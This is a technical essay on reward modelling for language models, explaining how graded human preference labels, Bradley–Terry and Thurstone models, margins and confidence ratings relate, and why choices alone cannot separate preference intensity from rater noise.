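# Separating preference intensity from rater confidence in reward modelling

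## What a graded preference label can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find that response. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful response, but most people can pick the better of two, and these picks become training data. Raters often also mark the chosen response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. This graded label has a direction (which response the rater prefers) and a level. The level may reflect how much better the preferred response is, how sure the rater is of having picked correctly, or a blend of the two that varies between raters and between pairs.

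### How comparisons train a reward model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater compares them. Developers use many such comparisons to train the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a score. The original language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment that provides rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn the rewards from people. The preferences are relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better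 than the other one, and both may be wrong.

The usual bridge between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B equal to A's share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Reward models work with scores r that can take any value, positive or negative, so p becomes e^r. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

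P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap, and nothing else about the scores matters: 3 and 1 give the same probability as 103 and 101. In both cases the gap is 2, e^−2 is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or 0.88. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

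To train the model, developers minimise the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all comparisons. Suppose the model currently scores A two points above B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose B, it is 2.13, and training pulls the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The strength of the pull from a single comparison equals the probability that the model still gives to the choice the rater did not make. At a gap of 2 in the right direction that is 0.12, against 0.5 at a gap of 0, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect.

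This loss doesn't take grades into account, so "slightly better" and "much better" produce the same number. According to Lambert, the most common practice is still to reduce graded labels to chosen and rejected before training. Meta used the grades in Llama 2 through a margin, an amount subtracted from the reward gap in the loss so that training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

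A reward model trained only on which answer raters preferred still gives some pairs a gap of 2 and others a gap of 0.2. These gaps are the log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over the other. Whether they also track how much better one answer is depends on the noise scale, which is the spread of random variation in judgements, because each gap reflects the true difference divided by that scale.

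### Intensity, confidence and agreement

Most graded scales are officially meant to record preference intensity, which is how much better the rater judges the preferred output to be. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes such a scale as recording "not just which answer wins, but by how much". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines its levels by how much better one response is than the other, but its level zero covers both a rater who finds the two responses about equal and a rater who is unsure which is better. The first rater can be completely sure of the tie, while the second may suspect that the difference is enormous. Even this carefully defined intensity scale therefore also records confidence at its midpoint.

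Rater confidence is how sure one rater is that the stated direction is right. It differs from how sure the rater is about the size of the difference, and psychologists who study everyday choices have found it useful to distinguish the two. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, reserve "certainty" for how sure a person feels about a value rating and "confidence" for how sure they feel that the chosen item is the better one. In one of their experiments, 50 people rated how pleased they would be to eat various snacks and how sure they were of each rating. They also chose between pairs of snacks and said how sure they were of each choice. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, asked 107 people the same kinds of questions, so it is at least feasible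 to ask for value, certainty and confidence separately.

The answers are related but not interchangeable. People who felt certain of their value ratings also tended to feel confident in their choices. The certainty reports were also somewhat informative. In another experiment by Lee and Coricelli, students rated 200 snacks three times, and the ratings a student felt surer of varied less between rounds. The link was modest, with a median correlation of −0.245 between certainty and variability.

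These experiments concerned the value of single items. For a pair of outputs, the counterpart is certainty about the size of the difference, which a rater can have without being confident about which output is better, and vice versa. A rater who spots an overdose in one answer knows that the other answer is better, but may not know whether the mistake would cause a stomach ache or a death. If two answers give contradictory doses, another rater may know how harmful a wrong dose would be but not which one is wrong. "How sure are you?", asked after a graded label, could refer to either kind of certainty.

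Agreement is the share of raters who prefer the same response. It doesn't show how confident each rater is. Ten raters may split evenly over whether a joke suits a reply even though each is certain, and a group who are all guessing may all pick the longer answer. The gap between the rewards a model gives two responses isn't a reliable measure of agreement either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that, among pairs labelled by several people, reward models gave disputed pairs gaps much like those of pairs on which no rater had rejected the majority's choice. This held even when the training data included every individual rater's label.

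Grades carry some information about agreement between raters. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset from Nvidia in which raters grade each pair from −3 to 3 with no zero. The audit tests whether stronger grades from the other raters predict that a held-out rater will side with them. It includes only pairs with at least two other raters, all of whom prefer the same response. The result supports the relevance of the grades, but it does not establish that the levels are evenly spaced or that they work as confidence probabilities. A stronger grade could come from a larger difference between the responses or only from less noise around that difference.

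### Four pairs of answers

Four cases show how far intensity and confidence can diverge. The numbers are invented for illustration. A typo makes an answer worse by 1 unit, and a dangerous dose makes it worse by 10.

- **Sure and large.** Someone asks how much of a medicine to give a child. One answer is right and the other gives a dose that the rater, a nurse, recognises as dangerous. The nurse is 99% sure of the direction.
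- **Sure and small.** Two answers are identical except that one contains a typo. The rater is again 99% sure.
- **Unsure and large.** Two answers give contradictory doses. The rater has no medical training and cannot tell which is right, though the wrong one would be far worse. One answer sounds a little more careful, so the rater leans towards it with 55% confidence.
- **Unsure and small.** Two drafts of a thank-you note differ in a few words. The rater leans towards one of them, also with 55% confidence.

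On a four-level scale of "much better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better", one rater could use the level to report the size of the difference between two responses, regardless of which is better. Another could use it to report confidence that the chosen response is better. A third could combine the two and report the expected difference, which is c × s − (1 − c) × s, or (2c − 1) × s, for confidence c and size s.

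| Pair | Confidence | Size | Expected difference | Level, if it means size | Level, if it means confidence | Level, if it means expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 0.99 | 10 | 9.8 | much better | much better | much better |
| Typo | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | slightly better | much better | slightly better |
| Contradictory doses | 0.55 | 10 | 1.0 | much better | slightly better | slightly better |
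| Thank-you notes | 0.55 | 1 | 0.1 | slightly better | slightly better | negligibly better |

In the last column, the typo and the contradictory doses get the same label. A careful rater could label them this way, because someone asked how much better one answer is, all things considered, might well discount a large difference by the chance that they have picked the wrong answer. The two pairs also get the same label if a rater switches meaning midway, grading the typo by its size and the doses by confidence. The other two readings separate these pairs but merge others: a scale of size gives the contradictory doses the same label as the recognised overdose, and a scale of confidence gives the typo the same label as that overdose. Four levels are enough to give each of the four pairs its own label, but the levels form a single ordering, while the pairs differ in both size and confidence.

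Rating both pairs "slightly better" is a problem because the two labels need opposite handling. The typo label is reliable, but the difference it records is trivial. The label on the contradictory doses is close to a random guess about a serious matter. A developer who knew that would send the pair to a pharmacist, but "slightly better" alone doesn't distinguish it from the typo case.

Training methods that use the grades must still interpret them. Among the methods Afsharrad and colleagues review, a margin treats the level as a distance between scores, while a soft label treats it as a probability that the preference is correct, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels from the strongest preference to the weakest. In the typo example, if the rater chooses "slightly better", the third level, a soft label of 0.75 would train the model to treat a near-certain judgement as having a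 one-in-four chance of being wrong.

### What intensity and confidence are for

Preference intensity helps decide trade-offs between answers, which arise because training cannot improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Which of these increases are acceptable depends on how much each answer matters. In the paper's example, one model wins on two prompts out of three through better polish, worth 0.2 each, and the other wins on the remaining prompt by removing a critical medical error, worth 100. Counting wins selects the first model, even though the second model's improvement is worth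 far more.

They then prove that no algorithm using preference directions alone can pick the most preferred model in every case. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how badly direction-only training does on ordinary data. They also object to inferring intensity through Bradley–Terry, because correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so the model would assign them equal importance. Most datasets also hold only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to work out a choice frequency.

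Choices under risk also require intensity. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe a system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the good result is worth 1, the mediocre one is worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the catastrophe is worth −5, the risky action averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and is better. If it is worth −20, the risky action averages −1.1 and the safe action is better. The three outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so directional labels on them, however many, can't show which action to choose. Kaufmann and colleagues add that intensity helps a model generalise. For example, if A is strongly preferred to C but only weakly preferred to B, then B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared them.

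A developer can use confidence to decide whether to give a label less weight, have someone check it, or discard it. There is some evidence that discarding low-confidence labels can improve results. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled pairs for training a larger one. Keeping only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, measured with a separate "gold" reward, against 66.7% with all the model's labels and 65.7% with human labels. Confidence in that paper is a score computed from a model, and people's reports of how sure they feel may behave differently. A filter like this would also discard the labels for the contradictory doses and the thank-you notes among the first. That is sensible for the notes, but the doses should get a second opinion, and a developer needs to know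 intensity as well as confidence to treat the two differently.

### The order of the work

Anyone who collects or uses graded labels first needs to understand what ungraded choices can reveal, and why they cannot separate intensity from noise. They also need to know what a confidence rating measures, because that affects how to word the questions for raters. Response times and comparisons between comparisons offer a way to infer intensity without asking for it directly. Once the labels exist, a developer can test what the grades measure and decide how to combine labels from raters who disagree. These steps should come before choosing a training loss and deciding whether to give the reward model separate outputs for value and uncertainty. After training, the developer can check what the model's reward gaps mean and judge how much of the whole procedure the evidence supports.

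## Why choices alone cannot separate intensity from noise

Ungraded choices carry some information about intensity. Many raters pick the worse of two responses when the difference is small, but hardly any do when it is large, so the share choosing the better response rises with its advantage. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this pattern to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. His method requires an assumption about how noisy the judgements are, which researchers can rarely check using preference datasets for language models.

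### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

A person who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always pick the same one. Thurstone explained this by supposing that each look at a specimen evokes an inner value, which fluctuates around a typical level, μ, the specimen's place on the scale. The standard deviation of the fluctuations, s, is larger for specimens that people find ambiguous. In each comparison, the person prefers the specimen that evokes the higher value.

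If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the logistic function, and ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The square root is the spread of the difference between the two inner values. Suppose A lies 5 units above B and the standard deviations are 3 and 4. With no correlation the spread is 5, the ratio is 1, and the judge prefers A 84% of the time. But a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens at once, which makes ρ positive and cancels some of the noise. With ρ = 0.5 the spread falls to 3.6 and A wins 92% of the time, though neither specimen has changed.

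Thurstone used the formula in reverse, to estimate scale values from observed proportions. A separate correlation for each pair would add one unknown for every proportion, leaving more unknowns than proportions, so he assumed a single correlation for the whole set. The experimenter also sets one specimen's scale value to zero and uses its standard deviation as the unit. With n specimens, this leaves 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 proportions. At least five specimens are therefore needed, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns.

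Thurstone then listed five cases, most of them adding simplifications. The last, Case V, assumes that the fluctuations are uncorrelated and that every specimen has the same standard deviation, so the spread is the same for every pair and only the difference in value can change a choice probability. He thought this acceptable for coarse scaling but warned that the assumption of equal standard deviations "should not be made without experimental test". His later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, describes how to estimate unequal standard deviations from choice data and how to decide whether Case V is adequate.

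Such a test needs many repeated judgements, with each item compared against several others. A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt, so each response is compared with just one other.

### The scale that choices leave open

Reward modelling uses a logistic version of the same idea:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / q)

The noise scale q plays the same role as the square root in Thurstone's model. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser give each prompt its own q because some prompts, such as vaguely worded ones, may draw more erratic judgements than others. The Bradley–Terry model, the logistic counterpart of Thurstone's Case V, sets q to 1 everywhere, as the derivation in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit.

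On one prompt, the better response leads by 1 and the noise scale is 0.5. The ratio of lead to noise is 2, and σ(2) = 0.88, so 88% of choices favour the better response. On another prompt, the lead is 2 and the noise scale is 1, so the ratio and the share are the same. More raters would make the estimate of that share more precise, but could not show which prompt has the larger lead.

The same is true for any number of responses. If every reward for a prompt doubles and the noise scale doubles too, the choice probabilities don't change. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that give each response a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Because raters almost always compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ between prompts without affecting their choices.

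The four invented pairs of answers from the previous section illustrate the problem. Suppose each pair's confidence figure is also the share of raters who pick the better answer, and a Bradley–Terry model is trained on unlimited choices.

| Pair | True difference | Share choosing the better answer | Noise scale | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 10 | 99% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
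| Typo | 1 | 99% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Contradictory doses | 10 | 55% | 50 | 0.2 |
| Thank-you notes | 1 | 55% | 5 | 0.2 |

Dividing by the noise scale gives the typo the same weight as the dangerous dose, as Whitfill and Slocum objected, and gives the contradictory doses the same weight as the thank-you notes. This model would predict every choice as well as possible, but its estimates of the differences' relative sizes would be wrong by a factor of ten.

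Researchers who fit logistic models to consumer choices have known about this problem for decades. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that the unit of the utility scale in such a model is inversely related to the error variance, so coefficients from two data sets aren't directly comparable. Some later work tried to separate consumers who choose more randomly from consumers with different tastes. For example, *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports tests of a model with both kinds of variation on 10 data sets. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, call these efforts "misguided". They argue that the models estimate only the product of scale and taste, and that adding a term for randomness improves the fit only because it allows more flexible distributions.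 Similarly, if adding an output for noise to a reward model improved its fit to held-out choices, that wouldn't prove that the output measures noise.

### Differences noticed equally often

Early makers of quality scales, such as Edward Thorndike with his handwriting scale, assumed that differences judges notice equally often are equal. On this assumption, if 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, then B lies halfway between A and C. Thurstone (1927) gave a counterexample in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, though he remarked that the assumption sounds like an axiom.

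In his example, C is harder to judge than B, and B is harder to judge than A. Let the standard deviations be 2 for A, 3 for B and 4.5 for C, and let B lie 2 units above A and C lie 3 units above B. The standard deviation of the difference is then 3.6 for A and B, and 5.4 for B and C. The distance divided by this standard deviation is 0.55 for both pairs, so 71% of judges see the better specimen as better in each pair, even though the distance from B to C is 50% larger than the distance from A to B.

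Raters' choice rates can also differ when the difference in quality is the same. Thurstone imagined two specimens of equal quality, one easy to judge and one hard. Raters might prefer the easy one to an inferior, easily judged specimen 90 or 95% of the time, but prefer the hard one to it only 70 or 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on such comparisons would score the hard specimen lower. Similarly, a reward model for language models could score a sound but technical answer lower than an equally sound simple one.

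He thought equal noise was a fair assumption for lifted weights, where the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters keep them at the same temperature, but he doubted it for English compositions. Answers from a language model are surely closer to compositions, and their raters vary as well. Suppose that nurses have a noise scale of 0.5 on medical answers and other people have a noise scale of 2. For a true gap of 1, 88% of nurses but only 62% of the others will choose the better answer. A reward model would learn a gap of 2 from the nurses' labels, 0.5 from the others' labels, and about 1.1 from an even mixture.

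### Noise that varies within a prompt

If each prompt has a single noise scale, not knowing that scale distorts the estimated sizes of the gaps between responses but doesn't change their order. If noise also varies from pair to pair, the estimated order can be wrong too.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, attributes such variation to raters' limited effort. A comparison may be "hard because close", like the thank-you notes, or "hard because hidden", like the contradictory doses, where the difference is large but takes effort to see. Xing multiplies the true difference by an attention factor (1/q in the notation used here) and adds a default term for habits such as favouring the response on the left. If attention is constant and raters have no such habits, the learned rewards are the true rewards times a constant.

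A reward model fitted to choices can rank responses wrongly when raters' attention varies between pairs. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters find any pair involving A hard to judge, perhaps because A is long and tiring to read. At one noise level that Xing considers, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. The model ranks B first because B's large majority over C raises its score more than A's two narrow majorities raise A's.

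More labels or a larger model would not fix this. Xing proves that if noise can differ for every pair, any set of rewards that scores the majority's choice higher in each pair can reproduce the choices exactly. Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. When the signal is weak, halving the attention roughly quadruples the number needed to determine even which option is preferred.

Choices can sometimes show that a single scale with constant noise doesn't fit. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to C. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the direct comparison gives 0.4. Xing ran this kind of check on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds,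 against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single scale, though the misfit is small. Xing notes that pooling votes across prompts and people can create such inconsistencies even when raters are attentive. The check also requires a closed loop of comparisons, so it can't be used on a prompt with only two responses.

### Information that would fix the scale

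One remedy is to ask people to compare differences. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, give axioms for a person who can say, for any two pairs of alternatives, which pair is further apart. If the step from A to B equals the step from B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C, and repeated halving produces a scale. They prove that judgements satisfying the axioms determine utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. The entire set then shares one unit instead of having a separate one for each prompt, and statements such as "this difference is ten times that one" have a definite meaning.

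The axioms require, among other things, a midpoint between any two alternatives, which no small collection of items can provide. Comparisons of differences are also noisy, but the construction uses only the order of the differences. With enough repetitions, a majority can establish that order even if the noise scale is unknown, as long as the errors aren't biased toward one answer.

Suppes and Winet wanted to tie these judgements to behaviour, and one of their proposals uses a coin toss. Applied to the medical example, it offers a person two gambles:

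- heads brings the reply without a typo, and tails brings the wrong dose;
- heads brings the correct dose, and tails brings the reply with a typo.

Most people would take the gamble that risks only a typo. Since heads and tails are equally likely, this choice means that the correct dose and the typo are together worth more than the clean reply and the wrong dose. The difference in value between the doses is therefore larger than the difference between the replies. In another proposal, a housewife has a toaster and a waxer and can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her trade shows which improvement she values more, if the appliances neither complement nor replace one another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) see this reliance on choices as the distinctive feature of Suppes's approach, which breaks with the economists' doctrine that only the order of preferences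 has meaning.

Lotteries with other odds can measure preference intensity directly. If the best response has value 1 and the worst has value 0, a rater who is indifferent between a middling response and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst values the middling response at 0.8. Noise makes the point of indifference harder to locate but does not necessarily shift it. However, the measurement can be wrong because a person may treat a stated 80% as some other probability. Suppes and Winet point out that a well-known gambling experiment could measure utility if people took the odds at face value, or perceived odds if utility were proportional to money, but not both at once. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, give axioms under which choices yield separate measurements of utility and perceived odds.

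A price can provide a common unit because noise shrinks its weight in the same proportion as the other weights. Suppose a logistic model of consumer choices gives an accuracy improvement a weight of 2 and each dollar of cost a weight of −0.5. The improvement is worth 2 / 0.5 = 4 dollars. In a group with the same preferences but twice as much noise, the weights would be 1 and −0.25, and the improvement would still be worth 4 dollars. Hess and Rose describe models that estimate this ratio directly. The ratio puts the improvement on a dollar scale, though a dollar may matter more to some raters than to others.

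Judgements of single responses against fixed standards can also separate intensity from noise. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough if the noise is normally distributed. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements place a response above the lower one and 50% above the upper one, the response's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the first figure were 69%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. Their experiments take these labels from another reward model or from AI judges, so the unit is only as meaningful as those scores. Graded comparisons can also separate intensity from noise if the cutpoints between levels stay the same for all prompts and raters.

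### When known margins are enough

Developers who train with margins have already attached a number of reward units to each level, and it is natural to hope that these numbers fix the scale. Khorasani and colleagues work out when they do. In their model each comparison has a score,

score = (reward gap − margin) / q

and all comparisons for a prompt share the same q. Suppose that someone knows every score and every margin exactly, and wants to recover the reward gaps and q.

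In this example, responses a, b and c have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the noise scale is 2. The table gives the scores under two sets of margins.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Score if every margin is 1 | Score if the margins are 1, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b over c | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a over c | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Adding the scores for a over b and b over c, then subtracting the score for a over c, cancels the reward gaps, because 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. If every margin is 1, the margins leave 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the result must equal −1/q, where q is the noise scale. The scores give −0.5, so q is 2. If the margins are instead 1, 1 and 2, they cancel too, and the result is 0 whatever q is. With those margins, a noise scale of 1 and reward gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 would produce the same scores as a noise scale of 2 and gaps of 2, 2 and 4.

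The theorem covers any set of comparisons for one prompt. The margins fix the noise scale unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. For three responses compared in pairs with margins of 1, 1 and 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 work, so the scale remains undetermined. If all three margins are 1, no such numbers exist. A single comparison between two different responses can never fix the scale, but comparing the same pair twice with different margins can.

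If grades measured quality differences perfectly, the margins would add up around every triangle, as 1, 1 and 2 do, so the condition would fail. In this model, the noise scale is recovered from margins that do not add up, whether because of rounding or inconsistent grading. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that better grades would make it possible to recover the noise scale from margins.

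Real datasets almost never meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues checked the comparisons they used for training, excluding ties, from two public Nvidia datasets. HelpSteer2 has 6,765 prompts, all but one with a single pair of responses, and none meets the condition. HelpSteer3 has 22,756 prompts, of which 644 have more than one pair and 12 meet the condition. Eleven of these 12 have the same pair with different grades, and one has a closed loop of responses. The counts exclude one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself. Even at those 12 prompts, the theorem assumes exact scores, whereas a rater gives only a direction and a level. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one network to predict a scale from features of the prompt, rather than relying on the theorem to estimate noise.

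### Whether generalising between prompts solves the problem

A defender of ordinary reward models can reply that one network learns from all the comparisons at once, rather than estimating each prompt separately. Kaufmann and colleagues explain how such a network could learn intensity. The training loss is lowest when the predicted choice probabilities are accurate, and those probabilities depend on the reward gaps. Networks also tend to make similar predictions for similar pairs, so a thousand different pairs that each contain one typo can stand in for a thousand judgements of the same pair.

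Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a network working from numerical representations of the text can learn choice probabilities even when most pairs have only one label, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth reward function. The network has to generalise across responses, because a reward dataset may have only half as many comparisons as responses, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons. But a choice probability reveals only the gap between two rewards divided by the noise scale. To recover the gap itself, Sun and colleagues assume that the noise follows the same standard logistic distribution for all prompts and responses.

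The experimental support has the same limit. On simulated data, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the gaps learned by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model correlated with the true differences. Their simulated groups of raters differed in speed but had the same settings for noise in their choices. So the result shows that the model can learn intensity when noise is constant, but whether noise is constant is the point in dispute. They also cite the practical success of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would be surprising if the gaps were arbitrary. But a gap divided by its noise isn't arbitrary either, and as Sun and colleagues point out, picking the best response requires only the right order.

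Learned gaps are proportional to intensity only if the noise scale is the same for all the prompts, responses and raters being compared. If the noise scale varies, a developer needs something else that stays constant to correct the gaps. Suppose a typo does equal harm everywhere, but its learned gap is 4.6 on recipes and 2.3 on legal questions. The legal judgements must then be twice as noisy, and the developer could double the other legal gaps to make them comparable with the recipe gaps. An ordinary reward model doesn't make this correction, and the choices alone can't show whether a typo matters equally in a recipe and a contract.

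Comparisons across prompts would provide better evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, there is no basis for comparing the two, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt. If raters repeatedly compare two poems with each other, their choices give the difference between the poems divided by the spread for two poems. If they also repeatedly compare each poem with the same piece of code, those choices give the same difference divided by the spread for a poem and code. Dividing one result by the other gives the ratio of the two spreads, much as in Thurstone's experiments with five or more specimens. This works only if a poem is equally ambiguous whatever it is compared with, and choosing between a poem and code may well add noise of its own.

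## What a confidence rating measures

A developer who cannot tell a small difference from a noisy judgement could ask raters how sure they are. Psychologists have long collected confidence ratings when people judge faint patterns or half-remembered words, and they often interpret the ratings with signal detection theory. The theory best fits tasks with right answers, so we start with the two contradictory doses rather than the two thank-you notes.

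### Evidence, criteria and sensitivity

Signal detection theory begins with noisy impressions like those Thurstone described. Let x be a rater's impression of how much better answer A is than answer B, so that x is negative if B seems better. The standard deviation of x is the noise scale. The rater chooses A whenever x is above a decision criterion. An impartial rater's criterion is zero, but a rater who habitually favours the answer on the left has a criterion below zero when A is on the left.

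Suppose A is on the left, the noise scale is 1 and the better answer always leads by 1. With the criterion at 0, the rater picks A 84% of the time when A is better and 16% of the time when B is better. Moving the criterion to −0.5 raises these rates to 93% and 31%. The biased rater is right more often when A is better, but only because they choose A more often whether or not it is better.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a rater tells the two situations apart. It is the distance between the average impressions in the two situations, divided by the noise scale. Here, d′ is (1 − (−1)) / 1 = 2. Researchers can estimate it from choice rates alone by converting each rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve and then subtracting. The biased rater's habit changes the choices but not d′, since the impartial rater's rates give 1 − (−1) = 2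 and the biased rater's give 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.

Confidence ratings add cutpoints to the same axis. A rater might say "A, sure" when x is above 1.28, "B, sure" when it is below −1.28, and "not sure" in between. A scale from "B is much better" to "A is much better" divides the axis the same way, with different category names.

### Why an ideal rater is surer about larger differences

The ideal rater here knows their own noise scale and, before reading, considers differences of every size and direction equally likely. If this rater forms the impression x, their chance of having picked the better answer is Φ(|x| / noise scale), where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. If "sure" means at least 90% likely to be right, the cutpoint for "sure" lies 1.28 noise scales from zero, so it moves when the noise changes. The table compares this rater with one who keeps the cutpoint at 1.28 regardless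 of the noise.

| True difference | Noise scale | Picks the better answer | Says "sure", ideal rater | Says "sure", fixed cutpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 98% | 76% | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 40% | 69% |

Doubling the true difference raises the ideal rater's share of sure answers from 40% to 76%, and so does halving the noise. Confidence and intensity will therefore correlate across a dataset even if every rater understands the distinction. If "much better" labels tend to come with high confidence, that doesn't show that raters have confused the two.

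An ideal rater's confidence depends only on the ratio of the difference to the noise, so it cannot resolve the scale ambiguity left by choices. But it does reduce the number of labels needed. From one report of 84% confidence, a developer can estimate that the ratio is about 1, which would otherwise take many raters' choices. To separate the difference from the noise, the rater must also report the size of the difference. If an ideal rater reports a difference of 2 units with 84% confidence, the noise scale is about 2.

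Halving the noise makes the rater with the fixed cutpoint more accurate but less often sure, because fewer stray impressions land beyond the cutpoint. When the difference and the noise both double, accuracy stays at 84% but the share of sure answers rises from 40% to 69%. These ratings follow the size of the difference more closely than the chance of being right, so they work more like intensity grades. They are also better suited to fixing the scale, which requires cutpoints that stay the same. The experiments on food choices provide evidence on whether people adjust for their own noise.

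### Scoring the ratings

A developer who wants to discard doubtful labels needs raters who are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. They distinguish it from metacognitive bias, a person's overall tendency to give high ratings. In one of their examples, a woman answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and rates each right answer 90% likely to be correct and each wrong answer 80%. Her ratings average 86%, so she is overconfident, but they still separate her right answers from her wrong ones. A developer could use them to find her mistakes but should not train on them as probabilities.

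The usual score for this ability comes from a type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, where "type 2" refers to judgements about one's own answers rather than about the world. In 1,000 choices by the ideal rater, with a true difference of 1 and a noise scale of 1, about 841 are right and 159 are wrong. If "sure" means at least 90% confident, the rater is sure of 389 of the right choices (a type 2 hit rate of 46%) and 11 of the wrong ones (a type 2 false alarm rate of 7%). Lowering the threshold to 70% raises these rates to 81% and 40%.

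The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible bar. An area of 0.5 under it means that the ratings contain no information about which answers are right, and an area of 1 means that every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one. Joining the two points above to each other and to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.77. A rater who becomes readier to say "sure" moves along the same curve, so the area does not depend on bias, unlike simple correlations between confidence and correctness.

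The area still depends on how hard the task is. If the true difference is 2 instead of 1, the same ideal rater, following the same rules, gets an area of about 0.94. Researchers correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a rater's choices have a d′ of 2 but the confidence ratings give a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the choice and the rating. A low ratio can come from extra noise in that evidence or from cutpoints that drift between judgements, and meta-d′ cannot distinguish the two.

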